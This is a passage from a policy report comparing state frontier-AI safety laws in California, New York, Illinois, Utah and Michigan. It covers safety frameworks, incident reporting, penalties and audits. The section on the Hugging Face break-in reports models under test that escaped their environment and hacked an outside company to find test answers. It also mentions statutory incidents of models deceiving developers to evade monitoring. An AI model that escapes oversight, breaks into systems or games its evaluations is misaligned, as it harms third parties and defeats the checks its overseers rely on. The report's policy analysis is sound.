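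A published framework is still more than a voluntary pledge, because the state can seek a penalty from a company that breaks it. This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Anyone with the test results can see whether a company has kept a promise to block 95% of dangerous biology requests, but a company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards will rarely be in clear breach.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need to provide little more than basic product information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact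 material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 has stricter rules on honesty than New York's RAISE Act as passed, which prohibited only knowing falsehoods and omissions in or about the documents it required. SB 53 prohibits any materially false or misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, which on a plain reading includes statements in interviews and advertisements. The developer has a defense only if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

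The audit requirement that the legislature removed from SB 53 would have been narrower than SB 1047's. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols. The committee had delayed the start to 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

### Hochul's bargain

New York's legislature normally waits for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her, which gives her months to decide. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives the example of a ban on noncompete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023. Governor Hochul waited until 22 December to request it and then vetoed it. The RAISE Act followed a similar schedule, passing on 12 June 2025 and reaching her in December.

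In the meantime, two industry groups that had failed to stop the bill in the legislature turned to Hochul. By November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing her to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The bill's sponsors said in a press release that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

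Hochul's counteroffer was almost word for word the same as SB 53. It removed the main provisions that the industry opposed, according to *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy that Bloomberg Government saw on 11 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she treated it as her best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and the talks seemed to have stalled. Eight days later, they had a deal and she signed the bill.

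*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the memorandum Hochul issued when she signed the bill. She wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and that the agreed changes would add frameworks with standardized criteria. She had a point, because Print B did not explain what made a risk "unreasonable" or a safeguard "appropriate". The new text is much more specific about what a company has to write down, but it removes the vague rule on the decision to release a model without replacing it.

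The chapter amendment became the final RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as aligning New York with California. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article that Hochul had signed in December, so the release ban never took effect. City & State reported that developers would instead have to include a warning in their safety plans. The closest provision to this in the final text requires developers to summarize the results of risk assessments in the transparency report.

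The sponsors did win some changes to California's wording. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" them. A company could describe its approach with a statement of principles, but to describe how it handles a risk, it has to explain what it does. The attorney general could also cite the words "in detail" to reject a framework that covers biological weapons in a paragraph, but not one that thoroughly describes inadequate safeguards.

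New York also added a condition that California lacks. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, but does not have to mention the model's dangers unless the regulator asks.

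Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Two lawyers, Berman and Oberfield, concluded that the law did not go substantively further than California's SB 53. Their view is more accurate for duties before release. Gounardes had a better case on incident reporting and the new regulator, at least until Illinois required audits.

Tech:NYC, a group that represents New York technology companies, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

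| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, print A | RAISE Act as passed (print B) | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on release** | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Registration and fee only |
| **Safety document** | Protocol that meets the duty of reasonable care | Protocol that appropriately reduces risk | Protocol that appropriately reduces risk | Framework on how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Framework on how the developer "handles" ten topics, "in detail" |
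| **Test results** | Records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Published summary | Published summary |
| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | Every year | None | None | None |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | None | None | None | None |
| **Computing providers** | Must identify large customers | None | None | None | None |
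| **Employee protections** | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | None |

### One dangerous model under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $300 million on computing to train a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold. In its tests, people with basic laboratory training are three times as likely to write a workable plan for growing a known pathogen when they use the model without safeguards as when they use web search. The company adds a filter that blocks 85% of high-risk biology requests and wants to start selling access next month.

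Under SB 1047, the test result would have stopped the release only if the risk was still unreasonable with the filter in place. SecureBio has found that the best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests, so a court comparing this company with its rivals might well have decided that 85% was too low. The attorney general could have asked the court to block the release. If the company had gone ahead, a senior executive would have had to send the attorney general a signed assessment of the danger within 30 days, and an auditor would later have examined the decision.

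The question would have been the same under the RAISE Act as passed, in almost the same words, but the state would have had a harder case because it would also have had to show that an attack was a probable consequence of the release. The company's test results would have been useful but not conclusive evidence on that point. Rival companies' better filters would have helped the state show that this company could have prevented the harm.

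Under SB 53, if the company's framework bars the release of such a model until a filter blocks 95% of high-risk requests, selling access with a filter that blocks 85% is a violation. If the framework promises only safeguards that the company considers proportionate, the release is probably lawful. Either way, the company must publish a summary of the test results by the day of release, and it can't advertise the model as safe for biology if the results show otherwise.

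The company could also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Read literally, that deadline would let the company lower its requirement from 95% to 80% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework almost a month later. A court might not accept such an obvious maneuver, but the statute doesn't clearly forbid it.

The final RAISE Act would lead to nearly the same result. Its 30-day rule is identical, but the company would also need a registration on file, and its framework would have to explain in some detail how it decides that a safeguard is good enough. An unexplained promise of "proportionate" safeguards might fail that requirement. Ruling out such promises is the most useful effect New York's extra wording could have in this case.

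The difference between the earlier and later laws would be larger if the company published the model's weights. Anyone could then remove the filter, so the 85% figure would mean little. The company would have struggled to defend that release under SB 1047, which required a developer's protocol to cover the removal of safeguards. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would allow the release if the company's own framework did.

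### How company frameworks have worked

SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, so its effect depends on how much they promise. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low grades for how well they defined acceptable risk. Those grades date from before the law took effect, but the attorney general can enforce very little in a framework that leaves acceptable risk so vague.

Companies can also withdraw their most important promises. Only weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic withdrew its commitments to pause. Such commitments are the closest a company's framework comes to the release ban that SB 1047 would have imposed. But a company can drop them by publishing a new document with its reasons, whereas only the legislature could have removed that ban.

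The published reports have been more informative. The biological risk findings in Anthropic's 2026 system cards are roughly what SB 53 requires large developers to summarize, but Anthropic was publishing system cards before the law existed, so the law deserves little credit for them. SB 53 mainly stops large developers from quietly ending the practice.

Outsiders still have trouble checking the results because developers' reports give too little detail about the tests. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have required companies to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The current laws require only summaries, so a company can comply without publishing or keeping that detail.

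OpenAI, for example, unveiled GPT-6 Astra after warning that it might have "critical" hacking ability. SB 53 required the company to follow its own framework for a model at that level and to summarize its assessments, but California had no standard for deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Checking whether a company has followed its framework depends largely on internal records, which California does not require an independent auditor to examine.

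### The dispute over disclosure alone

Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that a state which requires only transparency allows a company to release a dangerous model as long as it discloses the danger. The text of both laws does allow this. Disclosure helps people who can act on it, such as a hospital that can buy a different model after reading about one's faults, but it does not help train passengers who are attacked with nerve gas.

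SB 53's final finding, in AGORA's copy of the text, is that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York copied the sentence. The finding is close to SB 1047's central duty, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it because it appears among the findings.

Defenders reply that fixed rules for such a young technology would soon become outdated. In 2024 Newsom wrote that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving". For example, in early 2025 a legislature might reasonably have banned any model that outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That rule would have blocked OpenAI's o3 within months and all of today's leading models, even though the largest laboratory trial found that models made little difference to what beginners could do. A company can replace an outdated test in its framework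 in a week, while a legislature may need a year or more to change the law.

But neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act as passed contained a rule of that kind. Their standard was "unreasonable risk," which can't go out of date the way a test score can. Hochul raised the stronger objection that companies would not have known what it meant. Courts usually work out the meaning of reasonable care by deciding many injury cases, and manufacturers learn from the results. There have been no AI-enabled catastrophes to litigate, so the first authoritative ruling might have come only after a disaster.

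SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem, because its audits, state regulations and list of factors for judges would have given some guidance on the standard before anyone was hurt. New York's legislature kept the standard but removed the audits and never proposed an equivalent of California's board, so companies and the attorney general had to guess what the standard required. Hochul's criticism was therefore fairer to New York's bill than it would have been to California's. She could have addressed it by asking for guidance on the meaning of "unreasonable", but the deal deleted the word instead.

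Disclosure laws also leave duties under other laws in place. The final RAISE Act expressly preserves them, so victims of an attack could still sue a developer for negligence if it released a dangerous model. The developer's framework and transparency report would be important evidence of what it knew. The risk of such a suit gives companies a reason for caution beyond the state's penalties, but it also encourages them to put as little as possible in writing.

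Independent audits are the obvious compromise, because companies still write their own rules but someone else checks their conduct. How much audits add depends on what the auditor checks. Under SB 1047 and New York's print A, auditors would have assessed compliance with the law's own requirements, including the duty to have adequate safeguards. Under the audit clause that California dropped from SB 53, they would have checked only whether each company followed its own protocol, so a company whose protocol required very little could still have passed.

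## Incident reports, regulators and penalties

California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's final RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but in most cases only after people have been harmed. For example, neither law requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft later leads to a death or an injury.

### What developers have to report

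The final Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, has the same four kinds of incident as SB 53:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

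Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to meet the threshold in that term's definition, which for deaths and serious injuries is more than 50 people. A gas attack that seriously injured 20 people would probably not count, even if a frontier model had generated the method for making the gas. Only the clause on deception can apply before any harm occurs.

### Following one report

In the hypothetical railway station attack, a frontier model helped a man make a toxic gas that seriously injured 60 people. Suppose one of the developer's engineers finds the man's conversations with the model at noon on Tuesday.

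In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The report is due even if the developer's investigation has barely started, but the developer can amend it later. California allows 15 days from discovery, which is a long time if other people are sending the model similar requests.

The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer may know very little if the attacker used a downloaded copy that somebody else had modified. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul said that a report on such a model could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.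 The final text omits that sentence but does not stop a developer from explaining what it doesn't know.

In both states, a developer that discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This deadline applies if the man is still at large with more gas. Read literally, the emergency rule has the same gap as the ordinary one. It applies only once there has been a critical safety incident, so neither law requires a developer that watches a user prepare a first attack to warn anyone.

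In New York, developers send incident reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The Office of Emergency Services has the same role in California. It or the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

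California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws, and even the copies that California's lawmakers receive may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Each state will instead publish anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Neither law lets its agency order a developer to suspend a model or repair a safeguard after an incident report. The agency can alert police or health officials, and the attorney general can sue if the developer reported late or broke its own framework. California's choice of an emergency agency makes sense for the first hours after an attack. New York's financial regulator has more experience supervising companies over several years, including on cybersecurity.

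Both states can also let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it. SB 53 has no such condition, so California could stop receiving reports directly.

### Weapon help before an attack

Developers often see signs of danger before anyone else does. A developer may find that its model has guided a user through making a nerve agent, but it can't see what the user does offline. A hospital may treat the victims without knowing that a model was involved.

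In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use this split to argue that some events should be reported whether or not anyone has been harmed. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Under one criterion, an incident should be escalated immediately if a model helps with a CBRN weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model. They based this criterion on the World Health Organization's smallpox rule, which requires countries to report even a single case.

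One paper found that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act usually require confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. The paper understates the gap in California's reporting rule because it quotes the definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which also counts stolen model weights that lead to property damage. The reporting rule counts stolen weights only if they lead to death or bodily injury.

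The ten cases provide less evidence about weapons than about cyberattacks. The Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent qualified for immediate escalation under the criteria, as intended. The only CBRN case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in it, and it was discarded under the criteria. The argument for early reports of AI help with weapons therefore rests mainly on who can see the danger and how little time there may be to act. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

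New York had already written a broader rule. The RAISE Act as passed covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The National Law Review says these events included theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of safety controls and unauthorized use of a model. Under that test, a developer would probably have had to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the model could help with a biological weapon. JD Supra says the reports would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division. The chapter amendment kept the deadline but narrowed the list of events.

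Requiring developers to report every weapon-related request would expose innocent users to investigation, because questions about pathogens often come from students, scientists and novelists. A regulator with a small staff also could not sort through everything that a developer's filters flag. A narrower duty would apply only when the developer concludes that a user has received expert-level help and appears to intend harm.

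These are weak arguments against reporting stolen weights. Thefts should be rare, developers can usually distinguish them from ordinary use, and the reports would be confidential. Waiting to report a theft until someone is injured could give the thieves time to sell copies of the model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested California's definition. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased one, with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the system connecting their test environment to the internet and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, because they inferred that the answers to the test might be stored there. According to the California State Assembly, the intrusion lasted several days before Hugging Face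 detected it. KQED reported that it involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, thought SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it to the state. He said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI agreed that three of the four categories did not apply, but found it unclear whether the category on deception did. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests that provoke deception might not have protected OpenAI. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived the company and that their conduct demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

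The public's information came from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it gave access. Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew. A confidential report to the state would have given officials a basis for asking that question, though it would not have told the public more.

Senator Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI also asked for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from test environments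 and entered the systems of three outside organizations.

That change would cover break-ins like these, but not cases where a person gets a model's help with a weapon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, recommends more broadly that California ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### New York's AI office

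The Hugging Face break-in would probably have gone unreported under New York's definitions too. But New York's regulator can add reporting rules without new legislation, because the final Act allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. A rule on stolen weights would fit that wording, although a developer could argue that the legislature had already decided which thefts must be reported. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power under SB 53.

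New York's office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua reported in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the Act. A new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and other funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments news site. DIGIT may need that help because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies it oversees.

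DIGIT opened registration in November, according to a Department of Financial Services announcement covered in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

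New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* has much stricter ownership disclosure rules for private companies than for publicly traded ones. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, and many large listed companies have none. The state could therefore learn who controls a private AI company, but it will learn little about one owned by a listed technology group.

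Large developers will also pay for their own supervision, in proportionate shares set by the department. If ten companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million a year. After notice and a hearing, a developer that fails to file its statement or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

Large developers in both states must also send summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York's office must agree to the change. The National Law Review reports that current New York guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

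These summaries may prove more useful than the incident reports. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The Hugging Face break-in involved such a model. A summary could warn the state about a dangerous ability before the model is released, if the company's own assessment was thorough.

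Narayan proposes that states share these confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York could do this fairly easily, because its law lets DIGIT send reports and summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Sharing would be harder for California, because SB 53 does not list other states' regulators among the bodies that may receive its incident reports. New York's confidentiality rule exempts the reports only from its own public records law, so New York would need the receiving state to promise to keep them secret.

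### Penalties and developers' revenue

SB 1047's main penalties would have depended on the cost of the computing used to train the model. They would have applied to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The RAISE Act as passed set fixed limits on penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Those limits were ten times the ones in the final law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
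|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting deadline** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Stolen weights, no injury** | Reportable if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| **Maximum for a first violation** | 10% of the training computing cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
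| **Maximum for a later violation** | 30% of the training computing cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 1047's penalty limits would have risen with the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $300 million to train, they would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for later ones. Under the current laws, the limit does not depend on training cost.

A company just over the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or about $1 million every minute and a half. If releasing a model a week early brings in more than the fine, the fine alone won't stop a company from breaking its own framework.

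Several violations could add up to a larger penalty, but neither law explains how to count them. A false statement in five documents might be one violation or five. New York's law sets a daily penalty for failing to register but not for failing to report an incident, so a company could argue that a report three months late is a single violation. Beyond any penalty, a lawsuit could make public the facts that the reporting rules keep confidential, and it might prompt questions from customers or insurers.

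The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical safety incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to report. This omission is strange because the California legislature warned about smaller companies' models.

### Private lawsuits and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under either law. Victims of an attack can still sue for negligence, but New York's Act confirms that a large developer may argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. In a weapons case, the developer would blame the attacker, and the victims would have to convince the court that the developer's carelessness also contributed.

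Employees may be the state's best source of information about incidents that companies don't have to report. In SB 53, the California Legislature gave special protection to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A safety researcher who learned that model weights had been stolen could therefore report the danger to the attorney general even if the company didn't have to.

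Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

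New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but the state's general labor law protects workers, including former employees and independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labor law is broader than California's AI rule in that it covers contractors, but it does not require an anonymous channel or regular updates.

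In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws her office could use, including the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. Her office could try to use that law against a developer whose model broke into another company's systems, even if the RAISE Act did not require a report.

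On 17 November, James created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers later that month. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or considered cases over AI agents' break-ins, generally under consumer protection law. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months. California's first annual summary, due in 2027, should give some idea of whether developers have reported any incidents.

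## How Illinois, Utah and other states differ

Illinois took most of its frontier AI law from California and New York and added a yearly independent audit, which legislators in both of those states had considered and dropped. Bills in other states differed more. Utah's bill, which covered both catastrophic risk and child safety, failed, and a Michigan bill with a wider definition of harm stalled. Massachusetts negotiators are still discussing outside checks that would go beyond Illinois's audit.

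### How Illinois combined the two laws

Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed her first amendment to SB 315, an older bill titled only "Business-Tech", on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Republicans in both chambers co-sponsored it. Little of the text was new, which probably helped it pass. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to work towards a "de facto" national standard.

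Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the other states' definition of catastrophic risk, so it also would not cover the hypothetical gang that supervised its own cyberattack on an electricity company.

Illinois borrowed from both California and New York where their laws differ. It took the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the registration duty, the fee and the $3 million limit for repeat violations from New York. It took the whistleblower protections and the idea of sending incident reports to an emergency agency from California, though Illinois developers must also send the reports to the attorney general. Illinois also used California's weaker wording, which requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic but doesn't require detail.

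A few provisions are unique to Illinois. Developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and cities such as Chicago may not regulate frontier models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when registration begins, but large developers do not need an Illinois framework or an audit until 2028. The Act sets no later start date for incident reports or transparency reports, so those duties also appear to begin in 2027.

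Edly-Allen also removed a clause stating that a company was not the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated person had made from its model, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The change took an explicit defense away from companies that publish their weights and left Illinois, like the other two states, with no provision on derivative models.

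Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, testified to legislators that three leading developers had found in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon, CNHI reported. His claim is somewhat stronger than that of OpenAI, which presented its safeguards as a precaution.

### What Illinois auditors will check

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside firm each year to check its compliance with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and honest statements. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The firm must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms do this kind of audit, but an accounting firm that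 has hired such experts could qualify. The developer chooses its own auditor and never has to replace it.

The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The final report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

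State officials may see no more of an audit report than the public does, because the Act gives them access to it "with redactions" on request. A separate clause keeps unredacted audit reports held by the state out of public records. The drafters therefore evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act provides no procedure for doing so. A New York bill, S10373, would let the attorney general inspect an outside verifier's full report, according to the text published by Smith Moses.

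If a company's framework promises a filter that blocks 95% of high-risk biology requests and the filter blocks only 85%, an Illinois auditor should catch the shortfall. The company would probably pass with the same filter if its framework promised only "proportionate" safeguards, because the auditor would have little to measure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from transparency to verification. That is right about verifying a company's own promises, but the auditor has no duty to judge whether the model is too dangerous to sell.

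The Act's rule on honest statements may widen the audit's reach. It prohibits materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and auditors must check compliance with it. To do so properly, an auditor would have to compare the company's public claims with its test records. A careful auditor could then find a misleading safety claim even if the company had committed to almost nothing in its framework.

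Developers have mostly come to accept this arrangement. Amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit contents and protecting proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, according to the Daily Herald. Legislators also delayed the Act's start by a year and ruled out private lawsuits under it. By August, OpenAI wanted other states to adopt a uniform standard in line with Illinois's law.

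### The proposal to limit liability

In April, OpenAI had backed a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The bill, sponsored by the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a CBRN weapon or from serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*).

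A developer would have qualified for the shield if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. Victims can normally sue for negligence too, so the bill would mainly have blocked negligence suits after the worst disasters. In the invented railway station attack, the 60 injured passengers could still have sued the developer for negligence, but the shield would have applied if the gas had injured 100.

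This protection was also easy to get, because a developer could qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework law. Large developers already had to comply with California's SB 53, so they could have argued that they were entitled to immunity in Illinois without doing anything new. The bill had no revenue threshold, so the shield would have given smaller companies an incentive to publish safety protocols, but most of the benefit would have gone to companies that already had to make such disclosures.

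Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Wisor said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), which quoted Wired. The poll is weak evidence of what voters would think of a conditional shield, because an advocacy group ran it and the question was so blunt. Still, the bill was in a Senate committee in April with a deadline of April 24, according to PPC Land (2026). In May the legislature chose the opposite policy in SB 315, which leaves victims' existing rights and remedies intact. Cunningham became one of SB 315's chief co-sponsors.

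### Utah's child-protection bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he presented it to a committee with the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risk. Those running a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

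A revised version of the Utah Legislature's bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), was stricter on weapons than any enacted state law. It dropped the words "expert-level" and covered any assistance with a CBRN weapon that materially contributed to mass harm, even a lesson in ordinary laboratory technique.

The bill would also have closed the largest gap in incident reporting by requiring developers to report stolen or accidentally released model weights even if nobody had been hurt. They would have had to report a loss of control if it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which might have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But developers would have had 15 days to report, as in California, so the state could have learned of a theft long after the thieves had copied the model. The bill did not require an audit.

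Fiefia's announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (Utah Policy), put support among Utah voters at 90%. Deseret News (2026) reported that critics worried the bill would slow innovation and put Utah at odds with the Trump administration. The White House opposed the bill in writing. On 6 March the bill went into the House's file of bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50.

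It is hard to say how much the child-safety provisions mattered. They gave the bill identifiable victims, which catastrophic risk lacks, but they also gave opponents more to object to. Illinois legislators also proposed combining child safety with catastrophic risk in HB 4705, which stalled in March, and in SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for severe emotional distress to children. The bill they eventually passed did not include child-safety provisions.

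### Michigan and Massachusetts

Representative Sarah Lightner, another Republican, introduced Michigan's HB 4668 in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The bill resembles the early drafts of New York's RAISE Act more than the later laws. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets its harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. It covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, so the gang's $1.2 billion attack on the electricity company would count if the developer had made the attack substantially easier or more likely.

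The bill defines large developers by spending instead of revenue. It applies to a company that has spent at least $100 million on computing for foundation models in the past year and at least $5 million on one of them. A start-up with no sales would be covered if it spent that much. Large developers would have to publish a risk report every 90 days, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and hire an auditor every year.

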